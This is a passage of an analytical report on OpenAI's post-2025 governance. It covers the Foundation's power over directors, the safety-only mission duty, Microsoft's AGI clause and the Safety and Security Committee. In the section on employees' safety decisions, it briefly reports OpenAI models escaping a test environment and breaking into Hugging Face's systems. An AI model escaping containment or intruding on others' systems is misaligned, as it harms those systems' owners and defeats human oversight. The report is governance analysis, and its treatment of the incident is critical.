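Four is also a simple majority of seven, so the rule changes little on a board of that size, but it makes a dismissal harder as the board grows. OpenAI appointed two more outside directors in 2026. If nobody left, dismissing Altman would take the votes of six of the eight outside directors, compared with five votes under a simple majority of all nine directors. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI and the other three directors all supported the dismissal, so it would have passed the new test.

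If OpenAI Group's directors refused to dismiss the chief executive, the Foundation's board could still replace them with directors who would. This would take two steps, whereas the 2023 board needed only one, and the new directors would be making the decision on behalf of a company with investors rather than a charity.

In principle, power over the directors can make up for many of the powers the Foundation lacks. A director whom the Foundation can remove at any time has good reason to listen when it objects to a budget or a product. An ordinary minority shareholder has no such influence. But the Foundation cannot itself reverse a decision it dislikes, and can only try to persuade the people who made it or replace them.

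Replacing directors could be very disruptive, as the revolt over Altman's dismissal showed. If the Foundation replaced half of OpenAI Group's board over, for example, a lobbying campaign, it would risk another revolt. The threat of removal is therefore more credible in a serious, lasting dispute than over the many smaller decisions that determine how a company behaves. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit could intervene in those smaller decisions without replacing anyone.

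### Removal by the other shareholders

Shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain, which cited the company's certificate of incorporation. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months, which is two directors on a board of seven. This power is new for investors, who had no vote on directors under the 2019 structure.

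How hard this power is to use depends on which shares can vote. The coalition refers simply to the company's shareholders and assumes the Foundation's own 26% counts. The California Attorney General's memorandum implies that Class B shares carry a vote on directors but does not list the other classes that do. The calculation below assumes that every ordinary share has one vote. If some investors hold non-voting shares, the Foundation's position is stronger than the calculation suggests.

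At the closing, the Foundation held 26% of the company and other shareholders held 74%. To remove a director over the Foundation's opposition, the other shareholders would need two-thirds of all the votes, which is about 90% of the shares they held. The Foundation could not block such a removal alone, since that takes just over a third of the votes, but it would need allies with only a little more than 7%. By the end of 2025, Microsoft and SoftBank each held enough shares to make up the difference.

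If the rule requires two-thirds of all existing shares rather than of the votes cast, shareholders who do not vote would also help the Foundation. Many shares belong to current and former employees, some of whom probably would not vote.

The Foundation's position weakens as OpenAI Group sells new shares to others, because the Foundation then owns a smaller percentage of the company. In March 2026, OpenAI completed a funding round with $122 billion in commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). By June it was valued at $852 billion. If that valuation includes all the new money and the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its 26% stake would have fallen to about 22%. Not For Private Gain later estimated the stake at close to $200 billion, which is roughly consistent with this.

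The Foundation's stake seems to have been diluted only slightly since then. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described a deal that would reduce the stake by about another 0.2 percentage points. The table shows the effect of this and larger reductions.

| Foundation's stake | Share of the other votes needed to remove a director | Allies the Foundation needs to block a removal |
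|---|---|---|
| 26% (at closing) | 90% | just over 7% of all votes |
| 22% (estimate for late 2026) | 85% | just over 11% |
| 15% | 78% | just over 18% |
| 10% | 74% | just over 23% |
| None | 67% | just over 33% |

Even at 10%, nearly three-quarters of the other votes would have to be cast the same way. Not For Private Gain still worried that shareholders could use the vote against directors they considered too devoted to the mission.

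The Foundation's power to fill vacancies limits that danger. If the other shareholders removed two of seven directors, the Foundation would choose both replacements and could pick people with the same views. The shareholders could remove two more directors a year later, but the Foundation would fill those seats as well. Without the limit of one-third a year, the shareholders could remove each new director immediately until the Foundation picked someone they liked, which would largely cancel its power to appoint.

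With the limit in place, the vote is mostly a protest. It could make a nervous director pay more attention to investors' interests, and a company that needs to raise money could hardly ignore a hostile vote by 85% of its outside shares. But investors who agreed that widely could already apply more pressure by refusing to provide more money.

### The risk of directors whom investors cannot replace

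Shareholders can remove a member of OpenAI Group's board, but they have no power over the Foundation's board, which appoints the replacement. Fried and Reiter wrote that OpenAI's investors have no "kill switch", meaning an arrangement like the one at Anthropic that lets a large majority of shareholders dismiss the people who protect the company's mission. At OpenAI, those people are the Foundation's directors, so the claim is consistent with shareholders' power to remove Group directors.

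Many critics worry that such guardians will be too weak to resist investors. Fried and Reiter are more concerned that they will do too much, harming both the investors and the mission. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. As part of the deal, Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the company's social mission.

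In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel, against the directors' wishes.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal, which endangered the investors' money and ended with some of the most safety-minded researchers leaving for new ventures that could compete with OpenAI.

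The comparison is useful but imperfect. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. The directors may therefore not have been sacrificing profit for safety in the way the theory requires. There are also only two cases, and Fried and Reiter accept that such guardians might work well elsewhere. Still, both boards used powers they clearly had and ended up further from their goals. The Foundation could also end up further from its goals if it replaced OpenAI Group's directors without enough support inside the company.

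### Giving up the Class N shares, and mergers

The Foundation's right to appoint directors and its six approval rights last only while it holds the Class N shares. The California Attorney General's memorandum does not require it to keep them. The Foundation's board decides when, "if ever", to give them up, and could therefore end nearly all of the Foundation's formal power over the company with one resolution.

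The directors would have to justify this as serving the mission, and an attorney general could challenge them. The Foundation must also give California notice before it consents to a change of control or to an amendment that removes its right to appoint directors. The memorandum does not specifically mention a surrender of the Class N shares, though it would be hard to argue that a surrender was not a change of control.

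A merger could not easily remove these rights without the Foundation's consent. A takeover of OpenAI Group would probably need approval as a Deemed Liquidation Event. The approval required for changes that harm the Class N holder also covers changes made "by way of merger", so a buyer could not remove the Foundation's rights by merging OpenAI Group into a company whose certificate lacked them.

The Foundation has less say when OpenAI Group buys another company, because OpenAI Group can pay with new Class B shares. If the new shares made up a tenth of the enlarged company, a 26% stake would fall to 23.4%. The memorandum doesn't limit how often OpenAI Group could do this. The Foundation would have a smaller share of the votes to resist a director's removal, but its power to appoint directors would not change.

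### The planned public offering

A sale of shares on the stock market would be a more serious test. On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the registration document companies file with American regulators before such a sale. OpenAI had not decided on timing and wrote that "it may be a while", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

In September, Altman ruled out an offering in 2026. He said OpenAI had "a lot of stuff to do", including on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The offering is now expected in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). In the meantime, OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion privately. It had wanted $30 billion, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

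Neither the California memorandum nor OpenAI's description of its structure mentions a public offering, but the memorandum's wording favours the Foundation. The Foundation's rights continue for as long as it holds Class N, with no exception for a company that goes public. An offering of shares with a vote on directors would seem to need the Foundation's approval, since the exception for issuing Class B covers acquisitions and similar deals. If the public received shares without that vote, OpenAI Group would probably not need approval on this ground.

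The greater risk is that the Foundation agrees to weaker rights. Companies often adopt a new certificate of incorporation when they go public, and the banks selling the shares might argue that investors would pay more if the Foundation had less power. OpenAI Group could not make this change without the approval of the Foundation's board, but most of that board's members also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, which would be raising the money.

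Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI in September to confirm, in its first annual report on the mission, that the Foundation would keep its power to appoint and remove directors after a public offering. It also asked whether the safety committee's rights would survive, because they depend partly on a contract between the Foundation and the company. OpenAI's S-1 may contain the answers, but it remains confidential.

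Aguilar and Bracy warned that investors in the offering might not realise that the company's board is chosen by a charity legally bound to put its mission ahead of the share price. Their coalition asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, to make OpenAI disclose the risks of this structure in full. They think the commission should pause the offering or attach conditions to it until OpenAI does so. They are critics of OpenAI and are probably thinking more of the public than of shareholders, but the request is reasonable, because investors who understood the Foundation's rights when they bought shares would have less reason to complain when it used them.

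When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, it showed that a company can go public while an outside body keeps power over its board. As Stokel-Walker explained, a trust designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

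The Foundation's right is broader because it covers all of OpenAI Group's directors, so Anthropic's listing is only partial evidence that investors would accept such a right. The kill switch that Fried and Reiter described in May 2026 also gave Anthropic's shareholders a protection that OpenAI's do not have.

An offering would at least make the Foundation's powers easier to examine. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well such companies are governed because they are "not required to make very much public". Anthropic's prospectus showed who appoints its directors and how the votes are divided. A similar document from OpenAI should show which shares can vote to remove a director and the rule for dismissing the chief executive.

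### Protection from a takeover

Class N can protect OpenAI's managers from investors as well as protecting the mission. A bidder that bought every share the Foundation does not own would have at least 74% of the company. That is more than two-thirds, so the bidder could remove two of the seven directors each year. But it could not appoint their successors, so nobody can take over OpenAI Group's board unless the Foundation agrees.

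According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI was considering special voting rights early on as a defence against Musk. The coalition Not For Private Gain pointed out that the newspaper had said companies commonly issue such rights to "entrench the power of founders". The coalition argued that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, their power to hire and fire the company's board would be "effectively meaningless" as a form of nonprofit control. It would mainly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

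The two-thirds rule for dismissing the chief executive is open to a similar objection. By 2024, only a little over a third of S&P 500 companies had rules requiring more than a simple majority, according to figures from the voting adviser ISS reported by Drecksler. Most corporate governance organisations see such rules as a way for managers to entrench themselves.

This does not mean the Foundation should have weaker rights. A charity that could lose its company to the highest bidder would have little control, and investors had even less power over the board before 2025 than they have now. The coalition objects that the people using the rights may be the same people the rights protect. A bidder might want to abandon the mission, or might take it more seriously than OpenAI's current managers do. The Foundation could use its Class N shares equally well against either, so its directors would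 have to judge which kind of bidder they faced, even if their own seats on the company's board depended on the answer.

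## The duty to the mission and the governance of AGI

When the Foundation replaces a director of OpenAI Group, the new director takes on the same legal duty as the old one. In its follow-up letter of May 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025) treated this as a serious weakness in the Foundation's power to appoint directors. If the Foundation dismissed several directors for putting profit ahead of the mission, their successors would face the same circumstances and might decide that the law required the same choice. Whether that worry is justified depends on what the directors owe to the mission, and the recapitalization changed that considerably.

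### From priority to balance

Until October 2025, the business belonged to a limited liability company, a form that lets owners set most of the company's rules by contract, including its managers' duties. OpenAI used that contract, the operating agreement, to put the mission first. According to the passage that Not For Private Gain quoted, the company's duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The rule had no exceptions, so it applied to subscription prices as well as model releases. Managers could still pursue profit, but only as a means to the mission.

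Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, which Lawfare quoted in an article on the restructuring, requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) only to manage it "in a manner that balances" its public benefit with the interests of shareholders and of the people it affects. The statute assigns no weights to these. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed, free of personal interest and one that a person of sound judgment might approve. A PBC's board could therefore probably sacrifice a lot of profit for its mission, or a lot of its mission for profit, without breaking the law.

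This makes the coalition's argument about replacement directors a little too strong. The law would rarely force a new director to choose profit. Because directors have wide discretion, the Foundation can look for people who will give the mission a lot of weight, but it cannot require them to do so. An article in Tech Policy Press therefore argued, as the coalition had, that OpenAI should write the mission's absolute priority into the new company's certificate of incorporation.

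OpenAI has described the new duty in different ways. In May 2025, it wrote that a PBC "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission", which is close to the statute. On its current page about its structure, OpenAI writes that OpenAI Group must advance its mission and that this ensures the mission and commercial success "advance together", but a duty to balance the two matters only when they conflict.

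The Foundation's directors must put the nonprofit mission ahead of profits whenever they act for the Foundation, but OpenAI Group's directors must do so only on questions of safety and security. Some critics overstate this duty. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment from a year after the deal, claims that the agreement with California and the law require OpenAI to put its nonprofit mission ahead of profits, without limiting the claim to these cases.

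### The exception for safety and security

The journalist Garrison Lovely obtained OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation and published it with an article in his newsletter, Obsolete, on the day of the closing. According to the wording he quoted, the company's board "must solely consider the Mission" on "safety and security issues" and may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

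The exclusion of "any other interest" covers more than profit. Under the ordinary balancing rule, directors also consider employees, customers and others the company affects. On safety questions, OpenAI Group's directors can consider these people only as part of the humanity the mission is meant to benefit.

The California Attorney General's memorandum describes the clause as "consistent with Section 141(a)" of Delaware's corporation law. Section 141(a) puts a company's board in charge of its business, except where the law or the company's certificate provides otherwise. OpenAI used that exception to leave safety decisions with the board while limiting the reasons the board may act on. The memorandum probably cites Section 141(a) because the clause departs from Section 365, which requires the directors of every PBC to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others affected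 by the company's conduct, and its stated public benefit. An investor who lost money through a safety decision might argue that a certificate cannot override part of a statute. OpenAI could reply that Delaware law lets a certificate change the board's powers, and that the investor bought shares in a company whose public certificate contained the clause.

The clause is in Article III of the certificate, along with the mission, and OpenAI Group cannot amend that article without the Foundation's written approval.

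It is much harder to tell whether directors are following the duty to the mission, because it limits the reasons they may act on but not what they decide. A director who wanted to release a model could argue that the revenue would pay for safety research, or that a delay would help a less careful rival. Both are arguments about the mission, and directors could have made them under the old operating agreement too. An outsider would struggle to show that the director was really thinking about the share price. Not For Private Gain therefore expressed the hope that the attorneys general would require records of how the Safety and Security Committee had applied the mission, made at the time of each important safety decision.

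The clause also binds only directors, while employees make most safety decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its review that September, Not For Private Gain cited this and other incidents in rating OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only duty. But it mostly described decisions by staff. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". Even a very bad decision by an employee does not breach a rule about what directors may consider. A breach would be more likely if the directors had known about the danger and accepted it for commercial reasons. There is no public evidence that they did, so a rating much stronger than "potentially noncompliant" would not be justified.

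### What counts as a safety issue

OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security issues". Under the California memorandum, the exception includes all decisions that members of the Safety and Security Committee make in that role. The committee oversees safety and security processes "with respect to model development and deployment". Delaware's version of the condition, as Delaware News summarised it, refers to issues related to the OpenAI enterprise "and its technology". The word "including" in California's version implies that the exception covers more than the committee's decisions, but neither state explained how much more.

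In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview recorded a week after the closing, the host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that if the committee's members could define safety and security for themselves, there would be "almost no limit" to the constraints they could put on releases. His guest, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer and one of the organisers of Not For Private Gain, was more cautious. He said the mission now definitely controls decisions about safety and security, but not other decisions. It is difficult to determine which decisions count as safety and security.

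The exception clearly applies to releasing a risky model, the central example of a decision about deployment. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI Group's directors could not approve a dangerous model just because a competitor was taking the company's customers. But the exception doesn't always favour caution, because the mission is about benefit as well as harm, and the directors could consider what people would gain from the model.

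The exception should also apply to training. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training and testing of its Astra models until the work could meet stricter security requirements. In *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI wrote of "the reason to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". If OpenAI Group's board had to decide on such a limit, it would have to ignore the lost revenue.

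**The pace of spending on compute.** The exception plainly does not apply here, at least to the spending itself. A contract for computing power is a financial commitment, and directors may sign it because they expect it to be profitable. In *Our principles*, a statement published in April, Altman (2026) instead attributed "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" to OpenAI's belief in a future of universal prosperity. The balancing rule allows directors to act on either reason.

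Still, the spending can affect safety later, because a company with large bills has more reason to release its next model quickly. The exception would apply to the release, but not to the earlier contracts that created the pressure.

**Advertising in ChatGPT.** The exception plainly does not apply to a decision to sell advertisements, or to their price. OpenAI Group's directors can weigh the revenue against any harm to users' trust, whereas the old operating agreement would have required them to believe that advertising served the mission. Advertisements that exploited teenagers or people in distress might be a harder case. Altman wrote that OpenAI's responsibility to minimise harm includes avoiding "potential corrosive societal effects". If "safety" in the certificate included such effects, the exception would cover much of the design of a consumer product. The restructuring agreements do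 not settle how broadly to read the word, although California obtained a separate promise that OpenAI would continue to reduce risks to teenagers and others.

It is undefined whether the mission-only duty covers lobbying against a safety law. Not For Private Gain criticized the fact that the duty "does not explicitly extend" to lobbying, and the committee's remit concerns how OpenAI develops and deploys its own models. However, a law that required safety tests would directly affect both activities. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) put "frontier model safety, security, and accountability" under the heading of safety. A website heading is not a legal definition, but this one would make it awkward for OpenAI to argue that its position on such a law was not a safety issue.

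The classification would determine the grounds on which directors may oppose a law. The balancing rule allows them to oppose it because complying would be expensive, while the exception allows them to do so only if they think the law would be bad for humanity.

Whether a Pentagon contract counts as a business decision or a deployment decision is also undefined. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon in late February 2026, hours after President Trump ordered an end to Anthropic's contracts, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed it. Winning a large customer is an ordinary business decision, but deciding what the military may do with a model looks more like a deployment decision, and the same contract could involve both.

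If the exception covers the terms of use, the directors could not consider the revenue or the value of good relations with the government, and would have to ask whether the arrangement benefits humanity. The Charter sets a fairly demanding standard, because OpenAI promises there not to enable uses of its technology that would hurt humanity or "unduly concentrate power".

OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing the contract that gives the committee its approval right, as the coalition has requested. The mission certainly takes priority in decisions about releases, but until the contract is public, it is unclear whether the same is true of several other decisions that could matter just as much.

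### The missing word "safely"

In February 2026 a dispute began about the mission itself. Alnoor Ebrahim, who teaches at The Fletcher School of Tufts University, wrote an article that several outlets published, including The Week, under the title *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026). The word had been removed from the mission description in the nonprofit's Form 990, the annual return that American charities file with the tax authorities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed this description six times in nine years. Ebrahim wrote that the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI was putting its profits ahead of the safety of its products.

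Seven months later, Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, found no public updates to the mission since the restructuring and rated OpenAI compliant on this point. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI has described its mission in several documents that differ in wording and legal weight.

| Document | Wording of the mission |
|---|---|
| Charter (2018) | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A separate sentence commits OpenAI to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" |
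| Nonprofit's certificate of incorporation (2020) | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A separate sentence allows support for efforts to "safely develop and distribute" it |
| Old subsidiary's operating agreement | Ensure that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed" and benefits all of humanity |
| Nonprofit's tax returns | Earlier descriptions included "safely", and the latest does not |
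| OpenAI Group's certificate (2025) | The same mission as the nonprofit's |
| *Our principles* (2026) | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

The nonprofit's certificate defines its legal purpose. The description on a tax return only summarizes that purpose, so rewriting it does not change the directors' duties. The main sentence of the certificate, which 80,000 Hours read out in full, already lacked the word "safely" in 2020, five years before the recapitalization. Deleting the word from the tax return therefore brought OpenAI's summary closer to its legal purpose. The deletion may still reflect what OpenAI's managers wanted to emphasise, but it is weak evidence that they had lowered the priority of safety. Ebrahim's article also listed the safety exception among the steps that might help keep people safe.

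The change in the business's governing document drew less notice but had more legal weight. The old operating agreement referred to "safe" AGI and put that mission ahead of profit. OpenAI Group, which replaced the old company, has a certificate of incorporation that states the nonprofit's shorter mission instead. The safety exception makes up for much of the difference, but only for decisions that count as safety issues.

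The mission could also change again. In the California memorandum, OpenAI promised that the nonprofit's mission would remain the same "as of the Recapitalization", so the promise applies to the date of the deal. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in OpenAI Group's mission. The memorandum has no similar procedure for changing the Foundation's own mission, so the main protection there is general charity law.

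Not For Private Gain was more concerned that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, when building AGI is only one way to pursue that mission. The coalition cited a recent job advertisement as an example. An organisation that sees its purpose as building AGI would have little reason to let anyone else finish first, or to keep AGI off the market once it had built it.

### The right to govern AGI

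OpenAI once planned to treat AGI differently from its earlier systems. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were reserved for the nonprofit to govern. Investors would receive profits from the earlier systems, but AGI would belong to the nonprofit, a charity whose only duty was to humanity. The nonprofit could have sold AGI, restricted it, given it away or left it unused.

The most concrete part of this plan was a limit on Microsoft's licence. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The software developer Willison (2026) traced the wording of this limit over seven years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The limit depended on knowing when OpenAI had reached AGI, but the Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work,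 which is too vague to settle a commercial dispute.

In December 2024, The Information reported that an unpublished 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion. This test had little to do with what a system could do. A model might outperform most people at most work and still be unable to earn $100 billion because competitors offered something similar. Microsoft would then have kept its rights to a system that met the Charter's definition of AGI.

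The limit was also useful to OpenAI in negotiations with Microsoft. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it might make that decision too early. Windows Central mentioned claims that OpenAI had considered declaring AGI based on a coding agent that was better than an advanced human programmer. The limit was meant to protect humanity from commercial pressure, but OpenAI could have used it to get out of its partnership with Microsoft.

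### Microsoft's licence after October 2025

On the day of the recapitalization, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's licence would be exclusive until AGI.

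Under these terms, reaching AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusive position and perhaps some of its access to research. But Microsoft would keep access to the AGI models for as long as its licence lasted, so the nonprofit could no longer keep them out of commercial use by excluding its largest partner.

The companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed, but they amended the agreement two months later. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reported that the clause had been removed. The announcement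 does not mention the expert panel or the research methods, so it is unclear whether the separate limit on research still applies.

The amendment lets OpenAI Group sell its products through any cloud provider, but it gave the Foundation no new authority over AGI. In August 2026 Altman told Time that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. The nonprofit might have taken over at that point under the original plan. Such a system would not affect Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models under the terms the companies have announced since April.

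Not For Private Gain called this "a poignant loss". Whitmer said in the 80,000 Hours interview that it is hard to see how OpenAI can ensure that AGI is safe and benefits everyone while licensing it to a company it does not control. The guardrails in the October terms might help, but neither company has published them. It is also unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee could stop Microsoft from using a model it already had.

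The old right may have been worth less than it sounded. OpenAI never published rules for how the nonprofit would govern AGI, and under the reported financial test the right might have taken effect very late. It would also have concentrated a great deal of power in a small board. Altman made a similar argument against concentrating power in a blog post that Euronews (2026) quoted. He compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said the only solution was to share the technology broadly, so that "no one" has the ring.

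That is a fair objection to giving any single organisation sole control of AGI, but a weaker defence of the arrangement that replaced the nonprofit's right, because OpenAI Group and Microsoft can decide who receives the technology and on what terms, and their shareholders have a financial interest in those decisions. A charity could also have chosen to share AGI broadly. Not For Private Gain accepted that nonprofit governance of AGI might be hard to combine with OpenAI's plans to go public. That difficulty probably explains the loss of the nonprofit's right better than any worry about concentrated power does.

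The Foundation still has some influence over AGI because it appoints OpenAI Group's directors and the committee's authority applies to AGI as it does to any other model. That authority covers whether a system is safe enough to release, but probably not who can afford it or who receives the profits. Much of the mission's promise to benefit "all of humanity" depends on those last two questions.

### The promise to stop competing

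The Charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that is close to AGI and will help it instead, an unusual commitment in a competitive industry. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that it was concerned about the last stage of AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

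Nearly every part of this commitment needs interpretation. OpenAI did not say who would judge a rival's values, how safety-conscious the rival had to be, or what would happen if OpenAI was equally close to AGI. OpenAI probably came nearest to doing something similar when its board discussed a merger with Anthropic on the weekend after Altman's dismissal in 2023.

Under the old operating agreement, the Charter's principles took precedence over profit, so the promise was part of the contract that governed the business. Its position is now weaker, because in the California memorandum OpenAI Group commits only to "publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Delaware's condition is somewhat stronger because it also requires OpenAI Group to use those principles.

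Not For Private Gain welcomed this but pointed out that the promise does not legally bind the company because it is not in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation. The certificate sets out what the directors may and must do, and they cannot set it aside just because circumstances have changed. Amending it requires a formal process, and changes to the article on the mission also need the Foundation's approval. OpenAI can satisfy a duty to publish by leaving a page on its website. The summary of the 80,000 Hours interview describes the promise as still "binding", which goes further than Whitmer did. He said he would have loved to see some of the Charter in the certificate, and thought the Charter's inclusion in the agreements would at least guide the attorneys general.

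OpenAI now seems to rely on other principles in practice. Altman's statement of April 2026 lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It contains neither the promise to stop competing nor any reference to the Charter. The closest passage says that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That could mean a shared pause, which might be valuable, but it would not require OpenAI to yield to another developer. In June, OpenAI wrote that these five principles guide its work, including on public policy.

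Euronews reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. This was premature as a description of OpenAI's formal commitments, since the Charter was still on its website in September with the promise to step aside intact. But the five principles are hard to reconcile with the memorandum, which says that the Charter describes the principles OpenAI Group will use. A company can have more than one set of principles, though, and nothing in the new set openly contradicts the promise. Altman wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it remains committed to the promise and to describe how it has prepared to keep it.

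The safety exception might give the promise more force than its publication does, because the Charter lists the promise under "Long-term safety". If a decision to stop competing is a safety issue, OpenAI Group's directors could not refuse merely because shareholders would lose money. They could still refuse because they thought no rival was careful enough, or that humanity would be better off if OpenAI built AGI first, though they would be judging a competitor of their own company.

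## The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation can overrule OpenAI Group directly only on safety and security. It does this through its board's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a model without replacing any of the company's directors. Not For Private Gain called the committee's approval right the most important improvement on the December 2024 plan.

The committee predates the restructuring and began with much less power. When OpenAI announced it in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Taylor chaired it, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, who was therefore helping to review the safety of the company he ran. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June.

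After a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety practices, the board gave the committee a stronger role. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described it as "an independent Board oversight committee" and named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. The board set out the committee's authority in a written consent dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

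### Oversight, approval and the power to halt a release

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the committee belongs to the Foundation and keeps the authority it received in 2024. It oversees and reviews the "safety and security processes and practices" that the Foundation and the companies it controls use to develop and deploy models. The Foundation and OpenAI Group also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not explained what that right covers.

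The committee can halt a model's release or require OpenAI Group to reduce the model's risks, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Those thresholds come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company last updated in April 2025. OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the "Critical" level also needs such safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations. The committee "provides oversight of these decisions".

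Because the committee can go beyond the framework's thresholds, it can stop a model even when managers have followed their own rules, if those rules overlooked a danger or were too lenient.

It is less clear whether OpenAI Group needs the committee's approval before every release or the committee has only a veto. "Effective approval right" could mean either. With only a veto, a release would go ahead unless the committee objected, even if the committee had never heard about it. The memorandum adds that the right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", but the framework described that practice only as oversight of decisions by the company's leaders. Kolter has since referred to a "final review" of models, which sounds more like approval.

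The contract should settle this. OpenAI had to give it to California's attorney general and must hand over any important amendment, but it does not have to publish the contract or its amendments. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release the 2024 consent as well. The Foundation must also notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority. The attorney general has no veto under this provision and would probably have to go to court to stop a change.

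The memorandum requires the committee's chair to be a Foundation director without a seat on OpenAI Group's board. As chair, Kolter can observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He receives the information that the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they are given about AI safety and security. These rules apply only to the chair. In early September 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so the committee's other members had duties to the company whose releases they were reviewing.

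### Kolter's testimony about delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". "Many other times", it had asked for information or more data before the final review, which ended up delaying the model. He said the company had not pushed back.

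His account suggests that the committee works mainly by asking questions. That can be effective, because a company that wants to release a model next week has a strong reason to answer quickly if the review can't finish until it does. It also leaves little for the public to see, since a request for another test looks like ordinary preparation, while a formal order to halt a release might leak or appear in a report.

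Kolter testified under oath, but his quoted remarks omit most of what an outsider would need to judge the committee's independence. They do not identify the models, the length of the delays, the reasons for them, or whether the formal requests came before or after the recapitalization. A three-day delay to finish a test that OpenAI's safety staff also wanted would reveal little, whereas holding back a model for a month while a competitor released one would be strong evidence that the committee puts the mission ahead of revenue.

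The lack of pushback is also ambiguous, since managers may accept the committee's authority, or the committee may never have asked for anything they strongly opposed. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant with its commitment that the committee can halt releases. That seems right, because the commitment requires only that the committee have this power, and Kolter's evidence suggests that it does.

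### The Astra releases

After Kolter testified, OpenAI made several larger decisions, the first of which was to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days earlier, rated Astra as the company's first model with a Critical level of capability, in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release.

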